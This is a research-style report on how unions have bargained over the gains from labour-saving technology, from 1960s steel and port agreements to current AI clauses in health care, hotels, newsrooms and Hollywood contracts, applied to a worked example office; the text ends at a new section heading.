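In March 1963, Kaiser Steel and the United Steelworkers began a plan to share savings from any source at the mill in Fontana, California. The company compared its labour and material costs per ton with those of 1961 and paid workers 32.5% of any saving. Workers displaced by new equipment went into a reserve and kept their pay, although they could still lose their jobs if orders fell. In the example office, the same formula would give staff $3,250 of the $10,000 weekly gain. The plan avoided arguments over whether a saving came from the machine or the crew. Payments shrank after a good start, however, because further cuts below 1961 costs were harder to find. Workers on the mill's older incentive scheme often earned more than those on the plan, and the resulting disputes contributed to a strike in 1972.

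In 1974, the New York newspaper printers' union agreed to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* bring in computers that could set type without printers. In exchange, the newspapers guaranteed about 1,800 printers work until they retired. The *Times* set its last page in hot metal in 1978, and the newspapers kept their promise. But the guarantee covered only named individuals, and nobody replaced them when they left, so the union had in effect agreed to its own eventual closure. It merged into a larger union in 1987.

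In 1948, General Motors agreed with the United Auto Workers to raise pay by 3 cents an hour each year, about 2%, on top of cost-of-living increases. The annual raise reflected long-run productivity growth in the whole economy, so it did not require measuring the gains from any machine. In return, the union accepted that better machinery made the raise possible. The raise lasted in various forms until 1982, when the union gave it up to help the company through a slump.

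In the example office, a 2% raise is 60 cents an hour. At 2% a year, wages would take a little over five years to match the 11.1% that AI added to productivity. The staff would get the raises even if the tool turned out to be useless, so neither side has to prove anything about the software. The employer keeps the difference when its productivity grows faster than the formula's rate, and bears the cost when it grows more slowly.

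### The Atlantic ports since 2024

The ILA has since gone back to giving up less of its control and demanding more in return. Its 45,000 members struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work on the offer of a 62% raise over six years, which depended on reaching a deal over automation by mid-January (Fortune, 2025). They got the deal and ratified it in February 2025 with nearly 99% in favour.

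Under USMX's *Master Contract*, the top hourly rate rises from $39 to $63 by October 2029. A newcomer in that year will start at $30 and take four qualifying years to reach the top. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", as well as remotely operated cranes for unloading ships. For most other technology, including software, the employer must notify the union before buying it. The two sides then have 120 days to agree locally on crews and protections. If they fail, the question goes to a joint committee for 30 days and then to an arbitrator. A dispute that goes through every stage takes about seven months plus the hearing. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. Employers under this contract must argue their case before imposing a crew, whereas the Pacific employers in 1960 could impose one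 first.

The hardest bargaining was over the rail-mounted cranes that stack containers in the yard. The Journal of Commerce (2024) explains that one person in an office can run several at once. The contract lets employers install more of them but requires at least one operator for each crane whenever ships and trucks are being served at the same time. Crews stay the same on cranes already in place.

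Employers say this kind of equipment creates work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) cites a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers before it installed such cranes and nearly doubled its volume afterwards, while hours worked rose equally. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written from the labour side, warns that semi-automation still threatens jobs.

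At the Pacific ports, the dockworkers' union, the ILWU, accepted automated terminals in 2008 in return for better benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which paid hours rose more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. The Economic Roundtable, a research group, calculates that automation removed 572 full-time jobs a year at two of those terminals in 2020 and 2021. Both findings could be true, because an automated terminal may add hours by taking cargo from its neighbours while still using fewer hours for each container.

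### Would the same bargains work for AI software?

All these unions controlled something the employer could not do without. The labour historian Salem Elzway told Fortune (2024) that the crux of such disputes is workers' control of production. A crane was useless while longshoremen refused to work it, and a record company had nothing to sell without musicians. Office staff rarely have that kind of control over a chatbot. The employer can switch it on without their help, and the Danish surveys showed that many of them bring it in themselves. They can sell their knowledge where the AI system still needs it. Unions can also win contract terms on software, as the Atlantic contract shows, but the ILA won that clause because it could close every port from Maine to Texas.

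It also helped that employers bargained together. A single association bargained for the Pacific ports, so no member could undercut another by refusing to pay into the fund. Where outsiders could compete, the bargains weakened. Freight forwarders brought down the Pacific container tax, and non-union mines paid no coal royalty. Most firms that rent AI tools have thousands of rivals and do not bargain jointly, at least outside countries with sectoral bargaining. Musicians could bargain with the record companies only because the companies needed them to make records. The sellers of AI are few, as the record companies were, but they do not employ the office workers whose jobs change.

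Tons of coal, containers and records sold are easy to count. AI vendors often bill by use, so a royalty on AI could be metered too, but use is a poor measure of the work saved. On the docks, each dollar of royalty came from a ton of cargo that longshoremen had once handled piece by piece, whereas a dollar spent on AI might replace an hour of work or none. In the example office, the royalty would have to be 250% of the vendor's bill to give staff half of the net gain. Kaiser's method, which compares total costs before and after, fits an office better, provided that someone records the costs before the tool arrives. General Motors' formula fits best, though it ties raises to average productivity growth and gives workers nothing extra if AI raises productivity far more than that.

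The Pacific union also had time to prepare, since it began studying mechanization in 1957 and signed an agreement in 1960, when most of the containers were still years away. By contrast, an office can subscribe to an AI tool in an afternoon, and the vendor may replace the underlying model before a 120-day negotiation ends. The ILA's procedure starts when an employer plans to buy something, and it is unclear whether an update to software the port already rents would count. The ILA's right to demand an independent audit of whether a new technology performs as the employer described may suit AI better, because the audit can happen after the software has changed.

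Unions could also borrow from the 1959 contract, which preceded the famous one. The Pacific employers paid $1.5 million before anyone knew how much the machines would save or how to divide the money. In return, they could bring in labour-saving devices at once, but crew sizes stayed the same for up to a year while talks continued. An office union could similarly ask for a payment when the subscription starts, no job cuts for a year, and a date to settle the remaining terms once both sides have seen what the tool does.

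## What did the new-technology agreements of the 1970s and 1980s achieve?

The dockworkers and miners let employers mechanize in return for money. In the 1970s, unions in Norway, Sweden and Britain instead wanted a say in how employers brought in computers. Norwegian and Swedish unions got it through national agreements and laws, while British unions got it office by office. The British agreements brought information and some job protection but very little extra pay or free time.

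### Norway's agreement on computers

In late April 1975, Norway's union and employers' confederations agreed on a framework for designing, introducing and using computer systems. According to the annual report of LO, the union confederation, the framework covered every system that directly affected employees and their working conditions, and every one that stored personal data. Henwood and Wyatt, in *Managing Technological Change*, treat it as the model for later agreements abroad and cite its principle that the social effects of new technology matter as much as the economic and technical ones.

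Some of the groundwork for these agreements came from a research project for the Iron and Metal Workers, then Norway's largest union. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe it as the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers. One of the researchers was Kristen Nygaard of the Norwegian Computing Centre, who co-invented the programming language Simula. He thought unions needed their own understanding of computers before they could bargain over them.

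Nygaard later told a seminar in New Zealand that the Norwegian agreements gave employees the right to be informed about new systems, to be retrained and to take part in developing the systems. The Press' *Agreements on new technology 'still few'* (1980), a local newspaper article, reports that such agreements covered 90% of Norwegian workplaces. This figure is weak evidence of how many workplaces used the rights, because a national agreement binds every member firm at once.

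Staff could also elect data stewards, who kept watch on new systems for their colleagues. Under the 1978 Basic Agreement, a workplace with 51 to 150 employees could elect four shop stewards in addition to any data stewards (LO and NHO, 1978, English text). A Norwegian version of the example office, with its 100 staff, could therefore have had someone follow the new software without taking a steward away from pay or safety. The 1978 revision also strengthened workers' rights over personnel files. Previously, the firm only had to tell stewards how it used the files, but now it had to discuss with them what it would record, how it would store the data and what it would use them for. By 1982 the computer agreement had widened to cover "technological development" in general (LO and NHO, 1982).

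The Basic Agreement, which the two confederations have renewed since 1935, is the first part of every collective agreement between their members. Gustavsen and Hunnius (1981), in *Industrial Relations in Norway*, explain that unions may not strike over the meaning of an existing agreement and instead take the dispute to a Labour Court, usually within weeks. A steward could therefore challenge an employer who ignored the computer rules without relying on members' willingness to stop work. The Work Environment Act of 1977 also gave employees and their representatives the right to be informed about planning and control systems, trained in them and involved in planning them.

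Neither the main rights that Nygaard listed nor this part of the act gave workers a share of the savings from computers. Norwegian unions bargained over pay and hours in the national wage round instead. For 1976, LO aimed to raise members' real disposable income by 2.5% to 3% through pay rises, price policy and tax cuts, and demanded full compensation for a shorter working week due that April. Shop workers had already won a cut in their working week from 42.5 hours to 40. Workers could gain from these settlements whether or not their own employer had bought a computer.

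### Sweden's duty to negotiate

Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976 required employers to tell unions about their plans and negotiate with them before making a final decision on new technology. If the talks failed, the employer could still go ahead.

Deutsch, in *International experiences with technological change*, describes how unions used this right at Stockholm's central post office, where about 4,700 women worked. Management's first plan for reorganising the work threatened 500 to 600 jobs. In 1979 the two sides agreed on the goals of preserving the level of employment, improving the jobs and developing new services. Deutsch does not report how many jobs survived.

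In 1982 the Swedish employers' federation and the main blue-collar and white-collar union federations signed a national agreement on efficiency and participation. When planning a major technical change, the employer had to set out the likely effects on finances, jobs and working conditions, and unions had a right to take part. The company had to pay for training in the new work and keep workers' pay unchanged during it. The agreement's paragraph on technical change has no rule for dividing the savings. The unions accepted modernisation as a way to keep companies competitive, and by the mid-1980s Sweden used more robots per head than any other country.

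Deutsch admires the Scandinavian approach but warns against calling it an unqualified success. Even there, employers often left unions out of the main planning decisions.

### The British checklist

Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national union federation, was more explicit about money. Its report to the 1979 Congress gave union negotiators a ten-point checklist. *Trade Unions, redundancies and New Technology Agreements* (Maree, 1984) reprints much of it. The first point was "change must be by agreement". Employers were to share information early, plan for more output instead of fewer staff, retrain people without loss of earnings, and agree to trial periods and joint reviews. They were not to use computers to measure individual or collective performance.

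Two of the ten points dealt directly with sharing the gains. On hours, the TUC told negotiators to link every technology agreement to shorter working time. It wanted a 35-hour week, longer sabbaticals, earlier retirement on better pensions, and less overtime. On pay, it wanted employers to protect and improve incomes, reward new skills, and give manual workers the same holidays, sick pay and pensions as office staff. The report argued that the case for accepting new technology rested largely on a fair distribution of its benefits.

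The General and Municipal Workers' Union turned these ideas into a model contract in 1982. Under its terms, technological change would not reduce total employment, and wherever possible any saving in labour would go towards shorter hours without loss of earnings. If the two sides disagreed, work would return to the old method until they settled. In the example office, these clauses would have led to the 36-hour week at full pay. That leaves the firm worse off by the vendor's fee, so an employer would have needed another reason to sign.

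National employers did not endorse the checklist either. According to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, the new Conservative government said in June 1979 that it would leave such agreements to employers and unions, and would welcome them where they were compatible with competitive use of the technology. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the main employers' body, negotiated with the TUC over a joint statement. Nygaard believed in November 1980 that they had reached an accord, and the TUC's seven-page pamphlet *Technological change* (1980) is subtitled "a joint TUC-CBI statement". But according to Hansard (1981), the CBI reported that same month that it had been unable to agree on one. Most likely, negotiators drafted a text that the CBI then declined to adopt. Either way, British unions had to win each agreement separately.

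### What British unions signed

The Labour Research Department, which does research for unions, surveyed the results in 1982. Maree summarises its findings from 163 workplace questionnaires and 225 agreements. In offices, management had introduced new technology without consultation in only a third of cases. More than half of the agreements allowed further installations only with the union's consent or after the two sides had exhausted the negotiating procedure. Companies including Ford, ICI and Plessey signed such terms. More than half of the agreements also required management to give detailed information about the effects of any new equipment.

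Job protection was common but mostly weak. The agreements made three kinds of promise, and the table applies them to the example office, where the AI tool does the work of ten of the 100 staff. The table assumes that no agreement contained more than one kind.

| Promise about jobs | Share of agreements | Could the office still shrink to 90 staff? |
|---|---|---|
| No job losses | 8% | No |
| No redundancies | 22% | Yes, by not replacing people who leave |
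| No compulsory redundancies | 26% | Yes, by not replacing leavers or by paying volunteers to go |
| None of these | 44% | Yes, including by dismissal |

On these figures, about nine in ten agreements would have let the employer cut the ten jobs if it waited for workers to leave. About a third of the workplaces reported that new technology had already led to job losses. Henwood and Wyatt point out that promises to existing employees did not protect jobs with high turnover, which women often held, and that employers relied on that turnover to reduce staff. The TUC had warned negotiators about this in 1979, since a firm that shrinks by not replacing leavers shifts unemployment onto young people looking for a first job.

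Workers reported few financial gains or cuts in hours. They were more positive about the work itself, and about half said that their jobs had gained variety, responsibility or interest. Only 16% of workplaces used the new equipment to monitor performance, and about a quarter of the agreements restricted monitoring. However, the survey had no comparison group, and employers willing to sign an agreement may already have been better employers.

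Williams and Steward reached a similar verdict from a larger collection, a survey of 240 agreements from 1977 to 1983, published in the *Industrial Relations Journal* in 1985. In *‘They tell us after they've decided things’*, Payne, Lloyd and Jose (2023) summarise its main result as union influence that was often late and limited, with some gains. A 1982 University of Aston study, which may overlap with Williams and Steward's, concluded that unions had mostly reacted defensively to employers' proposed changes.

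### Why unions won procedures more often than money or hours

Agreeing to a procedure costs an employer little at first, while a shorter working week costs money immediately. Procedures could also benefit the employer. In one clause in the Labour Research Department's survey, the company promised not to use new technology until talks had ended, and the union promised not to strike in the meantime. This could be worthwhile for an employer that expected disputes over computers. The office with the 36-hour week would have gained no such protection unless the union offered it separately.

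The recession made the more expensive demands harder to win. Unemployment had risen steadily through the 1970s, and Brown (1981) expected it to climb much further. Rising unemployment left workers with fewer other jobs to go to and made saving jobs more urgent than shortening the working week. Markey (1982), in *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain*, adds that most unions went along with managers who invested very little in new technology during the recession. If so, many workplaces had little gain from new technology to divide.

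Local bargaining was another obstacle. In 1968 a royal commission urged British employers to consider replacing industry-wide bargaining with single-employer agreements, and many made the change. A firm that conceded a 35-hour week therefore could not count on its rivals to do the same. Maree reports a 1981 critique by Bratton and Waddington, who noted that large companies decided on investment at the top while unions negotiated at individual plants. By the time a plant's stewards saw the equipment, the company had usually fixed its budget and decided how many fewer staff it expected to need. A multinational could also put its next investment in a country where unions were weaker.

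The evidence is also skewed towards white-collar work, which may exaggerate the pattern. Only eight of the 225 agreements came from machining, assembly and other manual work. According to Markey, a few white-collar unions used technology talks to seek a wider role in decisions, while most unions treated the talks as ordinary productivity bargaining, in which workers accept a change in return for pay. Some of the money may therefore have come through pay deals that nobody classed as new-technology agreements. Workers in the Labour Research Department's sample would probably have noticed a large raise, but that sample provides little evidence about factories.

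Finally, the agreements depended on unions that were about to shrink. British technology agreements are not legally enforceable, so a clause requiring consent was only as strong as the union's ability to put pressure on an employer that ignored it. Deutsch put union membership at 55% of the British labour force in the mid-1980s, and by 2021 it was about a quarter of employees.

### The case for procedure

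Supporters of these agreements would say that raises and hours are the wrong measure of their success, because a right to hear about every future machine can benefit workers many times, while a raise for accepting one machine is a single gain. Early notice also helps in bargaining over pay, since a union that learns of a system six months ahead has time to record how long the work takes without it. On this view, the recession and the decline of unions cut short what the British agreements had begun.

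Norway is the best evidence for this argument, because its framework has lasted. It is now Supplementary Agreement IV to the Basic Agreement. Fellesforbundet, the successor to the union behind Nygaard's project, still teaches stewards in its training slides that the agreement governs the design, introduction and use of technology. The framework never needed a pay clause, because strong unions and full employment led to raises through the national wage round.

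The same slides give reason for doubt. Employers are supposed to discuss production, working conditions and planned changes with stewards at least once a month, unless the two sides agree otherwise, but more than a third of stewards reported meeting management less than twice a year, or never. A right to information shifts money only if someone uses the information in negotiations over money. In the early 1980s, West German works councils found the information they received about new technology hard to use, because unions and employers' associations did the main bargaining elsewhere.

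### Norway and Britain compared

Two recent studies help separate the effect of national rules from the effect of a strong local union. Lloyd and Payne (2025), in *Digitalisation, unions and ‘country-effect’*, compared five food and drink plants in Norway with five in Britain, choosing some with strong unions and some with weak ones in each country. The new technology was mostly robots and digital control systems. All 23 interviews, held between 2021 and 2023, were with union officers and stewards, so managers might describe the same events differently.

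| | Strong plant union | Weak plant union |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Stewards join project groups early and can stop some projects | Stewards usually hear after the decision |
| Britain | Stewards hear after the purchase, but save some jobs and block some monitoring | Stewards have almost no say, except over redundancies and some monitoring |

A strong local union made a large difference in Norway and a smaller one in Britain. At the well-organised Norwegian plants, stewards visited suppliers, sat on steering groups and helped to decide how many people each production line needed. At the two weaker plants, machines arrived without the stewards' involvement, although the stewards had the same legal rights. In Britain, even unions with more than 80% of the workforce as members had not won a new-technology agreement. One steward said of new equipment, "they've already purchased it and it's on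 its way in". Workers therefore seem to have needed both national rules and a strong local union to gain much involvement.

Four of the five British plants had more than 500 workers, compared with one in Norway. Large workplaces tend to have stronger unions, which should have favoured the British stewards and makes their lack of influence more striking. But the Norwegian plants had automated earlier, and their stewards may have had more practice.

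Unions in both Britain and Norway could do little about the number of jobs. At one British drinks plant, an automated storage system threatened the jobs of 50 forklift drivers, and the stewards' counterproposal saved ten. The union had won good redundancy terms, which weakened resistance because many people wanted to take the money and leave. At one of the well-organised Norwegian plants, employment fell from 1,500 to under 200 over 25 years. The union there used the productivity gains to negotiate pay and benefits above the industry's rates, and made sure that production workers retrained for the new roles. The few who remained received a substantial share of the gain per person. Those who left relied on plentiful jobs elsewhere and on public support for retraining.

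Payne and colleagues found less difference between the countries in supermarkets, where unions are weaker. Their 23 interviews, again all with the union side, showed that most Norwegian chains ignored the duty to consult. The exception was a cooperative where about two-thirds of staff were union members and the lead steward took part in technology projects from start to finish. Norwegian shop workers still did better. British stores set targets for how many items checkout staff scanned per minute and had cut jobs, while the Norwegian interviewees reported neither scanning targets nor redundancies. Payne and colleagues credit this mainly to national law and the Basic Agreement, not to the shop workers' union.

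The two studies suggest that where there is no strong local union, national rules work best when they forbid something. A steward can stop a manager from timing workers by citing the rule, but a right to help plan a system is of little use unless someone has the time, training and backing to exercise it. Pay scales also benefit workers who never attend a meeting. In 2021 a Norwegian sales assistant earned about £18.16 an hour and a British one £9.69, and Norwegian supermarkets generally followed the negotiated scale even in stores the collective agreement did not cover. Prices are higher in Norway, and most of the pay gap has nothing to do with computers, but the gap is far larger than any gain British workers got from their technology agreements.

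## What do today's AI agreements say about sharing the gains?

Unions bargaining over AI have generally won procedures more often than money, as British unions did in the early 1980s. Many contracts now require employers to give notice of new tools, and some protect jobs or restrict monitoring. Contracts that pay workers a set share of the savings from AI are hard to find. The closest examples are in film, television and advertising, where producers pay performers for the use of their digital copies.

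### What the clauses give

The table applies each type of clause to the example office, where AI does the work of ten of the 100 staff and leaves a net gain of $10,000 a week.

| What the clause gives | What the employer must do | Effect in the example office |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and talks | Tell the union about a tool and negotiate before using it | Waiting 60 days costs the firm about $86,000, unless it planned ahead |
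| Consent | Get the agreement of the union or the worker | The union can ask for any part of the $10,000 |
| Limits on replacement | Keep people in work that AI could do | The firm saves nothing on the ten jobs until people leave |
| Limits on monitoring | Restrict or explain the tracking of staff | The saving is the same, but the firm finds it harder to raise targets |
| Retraining and severance | Pay for courses or for departures | Half a year's pay for ten people costs $312,000, or 31 weeks of the gain |
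| A share of the gain | Pay out a set part of the saving | Half the gain is $5,000 a week for as long as it lasts |

A union can use a notice clause to win money by offering to shorten the notice period in return. But only a share of the gains grows automatically with the savings.

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 US union members in early 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Of these members, 38% reported at least one clause on automated management or electronic monitoring, and 42% did not know whether they had one. If those who gave an answer were right, the true figure is between 38% and 80%. The most common clause, reported by 23%, required notice. Among members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported a clause, compared with 36% of those with contracts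 from 2024 or 2025, so many of these clauses predate ChatGPT.

Kresge (2025), in *Negotiating Tech*, reviewed more than 500 US contracts and took technology clauses from over 175 of them. She was collecting examples, so that proportion is a poor guide to how common such clauses are in general. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, had 85 to 90 contracts with AI clauses by July. That was up from 58 in an earlier count by its parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

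Neither the survey nor the NewsGuild's tally counts clauses that share savings. The CWA's AI committee wants members to bargain for a "fair share" of the economic gains, but this is not yet a contract term.

### Kaiser Permanente

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a bargain over AI. It covers talks at Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit US health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, where the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. The researchers observed the AI talks in person and sat in on the unions' private meetings, but not on management's. They were not entirely detached, since Kochan had presented a plan for involving workers to both sides before the talks, and both sides could comment on the draft report.

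Kaiser and its unions were unusually well placed to reach an agreement. They have had a formal partnership since 1997, and one of its early agreements, still in force, protects staff against layoffs when technology changes. The AI talks could therefore leave job losses mostly aside. From May to August 2025, 17 union and 17 management representatives spent more than 150 hours on AI. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone proposes terms.

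The hardest question was what it meant to involve workers "at inception". Union representatives wanted to help define the problem before anyone chose a tool. Managers agreed that early advice was useful, but some thought workers could realistically join only when rollout planning began. They said that many decisions were confidential or needed specialist knowledge, and that Kaiser's regions bought technology separately. One manager warned that a promise of involvement at inception would lead to grievances because it is hard to define. The unions also asked for a list of AI tools already in use, but management replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

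The final text does not use the word "inception". Employees will have input at stages that "may include" identifying the problem. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss technology plans that affect two or more regions and make recommendations, but it has no veto. More than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers will also have a role in suggesting uses for AI. Kaiser must inform the union of new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but only "per local practice". Kochan and colleagues found no clear, enforceable limits in the preamble, which sets out the shared values.

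Negotiators approved these terms in August 2025, but agreeing on pay took another seven months. The unions wanted to recover what members had lost to inflation, while Kaiser said it expected hard times. The Alliance's unions struck for five days in October, and its union of nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii struck for four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser abandoned national talks and dealt with each local union separately. By March the unions had accepted a 21.5% raise over four years, the same raise Kaiser had offered in October, though the strikes may have improved other terms. The AI text became an addendum to each local contract.

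That text settles how workers are heard but doesn't cover money, although Kaiser already had a way to connect the two. A joint task force on affordability looks for savings, and staff across the workforce get bonuses when its targets are met. Some negotiators suggested giving the task force responsibility for AI, but the subgroup decided against this because its agenda was already heavy. Kochan and colleagues also worried that treating AI mainly as a way to save money would favour tools that replace people. If savings from AI still count towards the bonus targets, staff will get some of the gain through this older scheme.

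Some of the gain from AI could also be in the 21.5% raise, which is about 5% a year. If prices keep rising at 3.8% a year, as they did in the year to October, the real raise would be little more than 1% a year. The pay deal doesn't separate AI from everything else that affects what Kaiser can afford.

Kochan and colleagues credit interest-based bargaining for the AI agreement. The agreement was probably also easier to reach because Kaiser gave up only some management time and a little freedom to act alone, while the pay dispute was over a large and permanent cost.

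### Hotels, casinos and call centres

UNITE HERE, the main US union of hotel and casino workers, has won stronger terms on jobs. Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, summarises the union's own account for People's World, a left-wing news site. In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, the union decided to seek a general right to negotiate over new technology during the life of a contract, rather than bargain over one device at a time. It won that right, with up to six months' notice. The terms cover software and AI, whether the tools change jobs or replace them. Employers must also pay for training, keep new jobs within the union, and offer recall and severance to workers who lose their jobs. About two-thirds of the union's members now have such rights, up from a quarter at the end of 2019.

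These terms cost employers money, but the amount depends on how many workers the technology harms, not on how much it saves. One dispute came closer to sharing a gain. When casinos installed automated drink dispensers, cocktail servers recorded the bartending work they still had to do, and the union won the largest arbitration awards in its history. The union says the awards made the machines unprofitable. The servers were claiming pay for work the machines had shifted onto them, which is easier to prove than a share of the savings.

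The CWA represents workers in call centres, telecommunications and the media. According to the CWA's *It's in Your Contract*, a three-year contract at Frontier Communications in California includes a structure for dealing with new AI tools, and contracts for unionised Microsoft staff require notice when AI affects their work. At ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, AI must support workers and not replace them. Call-centre staff are particularly at risk of being made to work faster, because software can time and score every call. The CWA's bargaining principles therefore oppose AI that intensifies work or cuts pay.

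### What a notice clause did at Politico

A notice clause can stop an employer from using an AI tool, as the union contract at the news organisation Politico shows. The contract, Politico's first, was ratified in 2024 and requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that materially affects job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

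Politico launched two AI products without giving notice. One published live summaries of political events on its homepage, and the other generated policy reports for subscribers. The union first filed grievances in August 2024 and won an arbitration ruling on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that neither product had human editing and that both made factual errors. After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

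The remedy took more than 15 months, a long time for an AI product, and it removed the tools without giving journalists any share of the tools' earnings. The finding about errors may help unions less in future, because accurate tools would pass the same test. The duty to give notice and bargain applies however good the AI is, and a union that catches a breach could ask for money instead of a shutdown, though journalists who think a tool damages their newspaper's reputation have little reason to prefer money.

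### Payment for digital performers

Performers have won payment for particular uses of AI. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes between digital replicas, which copy a real performer's voice or likeness, and synthetics, which are AI-generated characters that do not resemble any identifiable person. The table lists terms from SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, as the union summarised them, and from its 2026 film and television contract and the 2026 writers' contract.

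| Use of AI | What the producer owes |
|---|---|
| A replica generates a performance in a commercial | One and a half times the session fee, plus the usual fees for holding and using the commercial |
| A film or television producer uses a replica that someone else made | At least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals where a live performer would earn them |
| A synthetic takes a human role in film or television | Notice and bargaining, with possible damages for breaking the rules |
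| A studio is paid to license performances to train a commercial AI system | Notice and, on request, talks about any payment |
| A studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system | Notice and, on request, talks about any payment |

According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers already needed consent to use a digital replica of an actor that someone else had made, but the fee was negotiable. Under the new minimum, the fee must be at least a day's pay.

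The actors' negotiators were expected to ask for much more. The "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, would have required any production using a synthetic performer to pay a union fund what a member would have earned in the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources called the idea a nonstarter. Such a tax would protect jobs better than it would raise money. In the example office, an equivalent rule would charge the firm $12,000 a week for the ten jobs taken over by AI. The firm would save $12,000 in wages but pay $14,000 for the levy and the tool, so it would keep the ten people and the fund would collect nothing.

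The union instead got a promise that producers will use a synthetic in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica. The contract does not define the phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. An arbitrator who finds a breach can award more than a human performer would have earned. This could deter producers almost as well as a tax would, but the union has to bring a case and win it.

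Writers got less. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept its 2023 rules and added the notice of AI-training licences. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI, but AP (2026) reported that 90% of those voting approved the contract. The guild had focused on the health fund, which is projected to get $280 million in new money from the companies over four years. When work is scarce and medical bills are rising, writers may sensibly prefer that to an uncertain share of training revenue.

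These terms would be hard to copy in an office. A digital replica is valuable because audiences recognise the performer, and one union negotiates with all the major studios. An AI system that drafts invoices may have learned from the records of thousands of clerks, and no one can identify any single clerk's contribution.

### European agreements

Unions in Norway, Finland, Germany and Spain have negotiated national or sectoral agreements governing AI, according to Kochan and colleagues. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, describes agreements by Ireland's Financial Services Union and Italy's SLC-CGIL, a communications workers' union, in *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*. Irish employers were as unsure about AI as their staff, so the union could present early protections as useful to both sides. The Italian case suggests that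 a union unable to stop a tool can still gain a say in how it is governed. Union leaders told the researchers that they needed outside help to design lasting protection against job losses.

German law lets works councils block monitoring software but mostly bars them from bargaining over ordinary pay, so their AI agreements will normally be about monitoring and training. A German union that wants a share of one company's AI savings therefore needs a collective agreement with that company, or a sectoral agreement that allows local payments.

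### Profits from selling AI hardware

Some workers receive a fixed share of profits from the AI boom because their employers sell the equipment. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips for AI servers, agreed with its unions in September 2025 to put 10% of annual operating profit into bonuses and to abolish the cap of ten times monthly base pay. Staff get 80% of each year's bonus at once and the rest over the next two years, and the formula is meant to last ten years. Every 10 trillion won of operating profit adds 1 trillion won to the pool, or about 30 million won for each of roughly 33,000 employees. Unions at Samsung Electronics soon complained about their own bonus formula, and Korean chipmakers and unions were still bargaining over such bonuses in 2026.

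These workers are sharing the profits of a product in short supply, and the company would owe them the same bonus even if its own offices used no AI. The size of the payments is therefore not evidence of how much AI saves in ordinary workplaces. The formula could work elsewhere, since operating profit appears in audited accounts and nobody has to work out how much of it came from AI. But in the example office, 10% of the extra profit would be only $1,000 a week, or about $11 for each of the 90 remaining staff. Workers would gain much more if the rest of the business were also very profitable.

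### Why unions put jobs first

Weykamp's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* reports that unions in contract talks are prioritizing protection against AI-related mass layoffs and excessive surveillance. For many members this is a reasonable choice. If the office picked the ten people to dismiss at random, and each was out of work for half a year and lost $31,200, every worker would face a one-in-ten chance of that loss, or $3,120 on average. Half the gain would pay the remaining staff about $2,900 a year each, but a worker has a 10% chance of not being there to collect it, so the raise is worth only about $2,600 in the first year. If the gain lasted one year, even a worker indifferent to risk would prefer a job guarantee.

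If the gain lasts longer, the raise becomes worth more than the guarantee, unless dismissed workers also have to accept lower pay in their next jobs. The choice depends on how long workers expect the savings to last and on who is at risk. Early evidence from Denmark gave workers little reason to expect much money. Members protected by seniority may prefer the raise, but AI could change experienced workers' jobs too, so fewer of them can feel safe.

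Unions also have their own interest in protecting jobs. If AI moves work to new job titles outside the contract, the union loses members and some bargaining power in the next pay round. UNITE HERE wanted new jobs to stay within the union for this reason, and Kaiser's unions raised the same concern. A clause about jobs is also easier to check than a formula for savings, since a steward can count the staff. But an employer can often still shrink the workforce by not replacing workers who leave, as most British agreements allowed in 1982.

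### Why employers resist a formula

Paying workers a share of AI savings revives the dispute over how much time the tool saves. A fixed payment avoids that dispute but leaves the employer with the risk. Suppose a tool saves a firm $12,000 a week and the firm promises staff $5,000 of it. If the vendor's fee then rises to $8,000, the firm loses $1,000 a week. A percentage of the gain would adjust automatically, but the union would want to see the vendor's bills and the firm's accounts. At Kaiser, management objected to union members joining existing technology committees partly because many of the committees' decisions were confidential.

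Competition makes employers even more cautious, because a firm may have to pass its gain on to customers and still owe its staff for the hours saved. A formula can also cause resentment within a firm, because staff whose work AI speeds up would get a bonus while a cleaner or receptionist would not. Sharing the money among everyone solves that problem, but then the union could ask for an ordinary raise instead.

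For these reasons an ordinary raise, like the yearly one at General Motors, may suit both sides better, even when AI helps pay for it. Workers whose contract has no formula may therefore still have received part of the gain from AI in their general pay. But a union that cannot see the savings will find it hard to judge how much to ask for.

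## Could AI pay for a four-day week?

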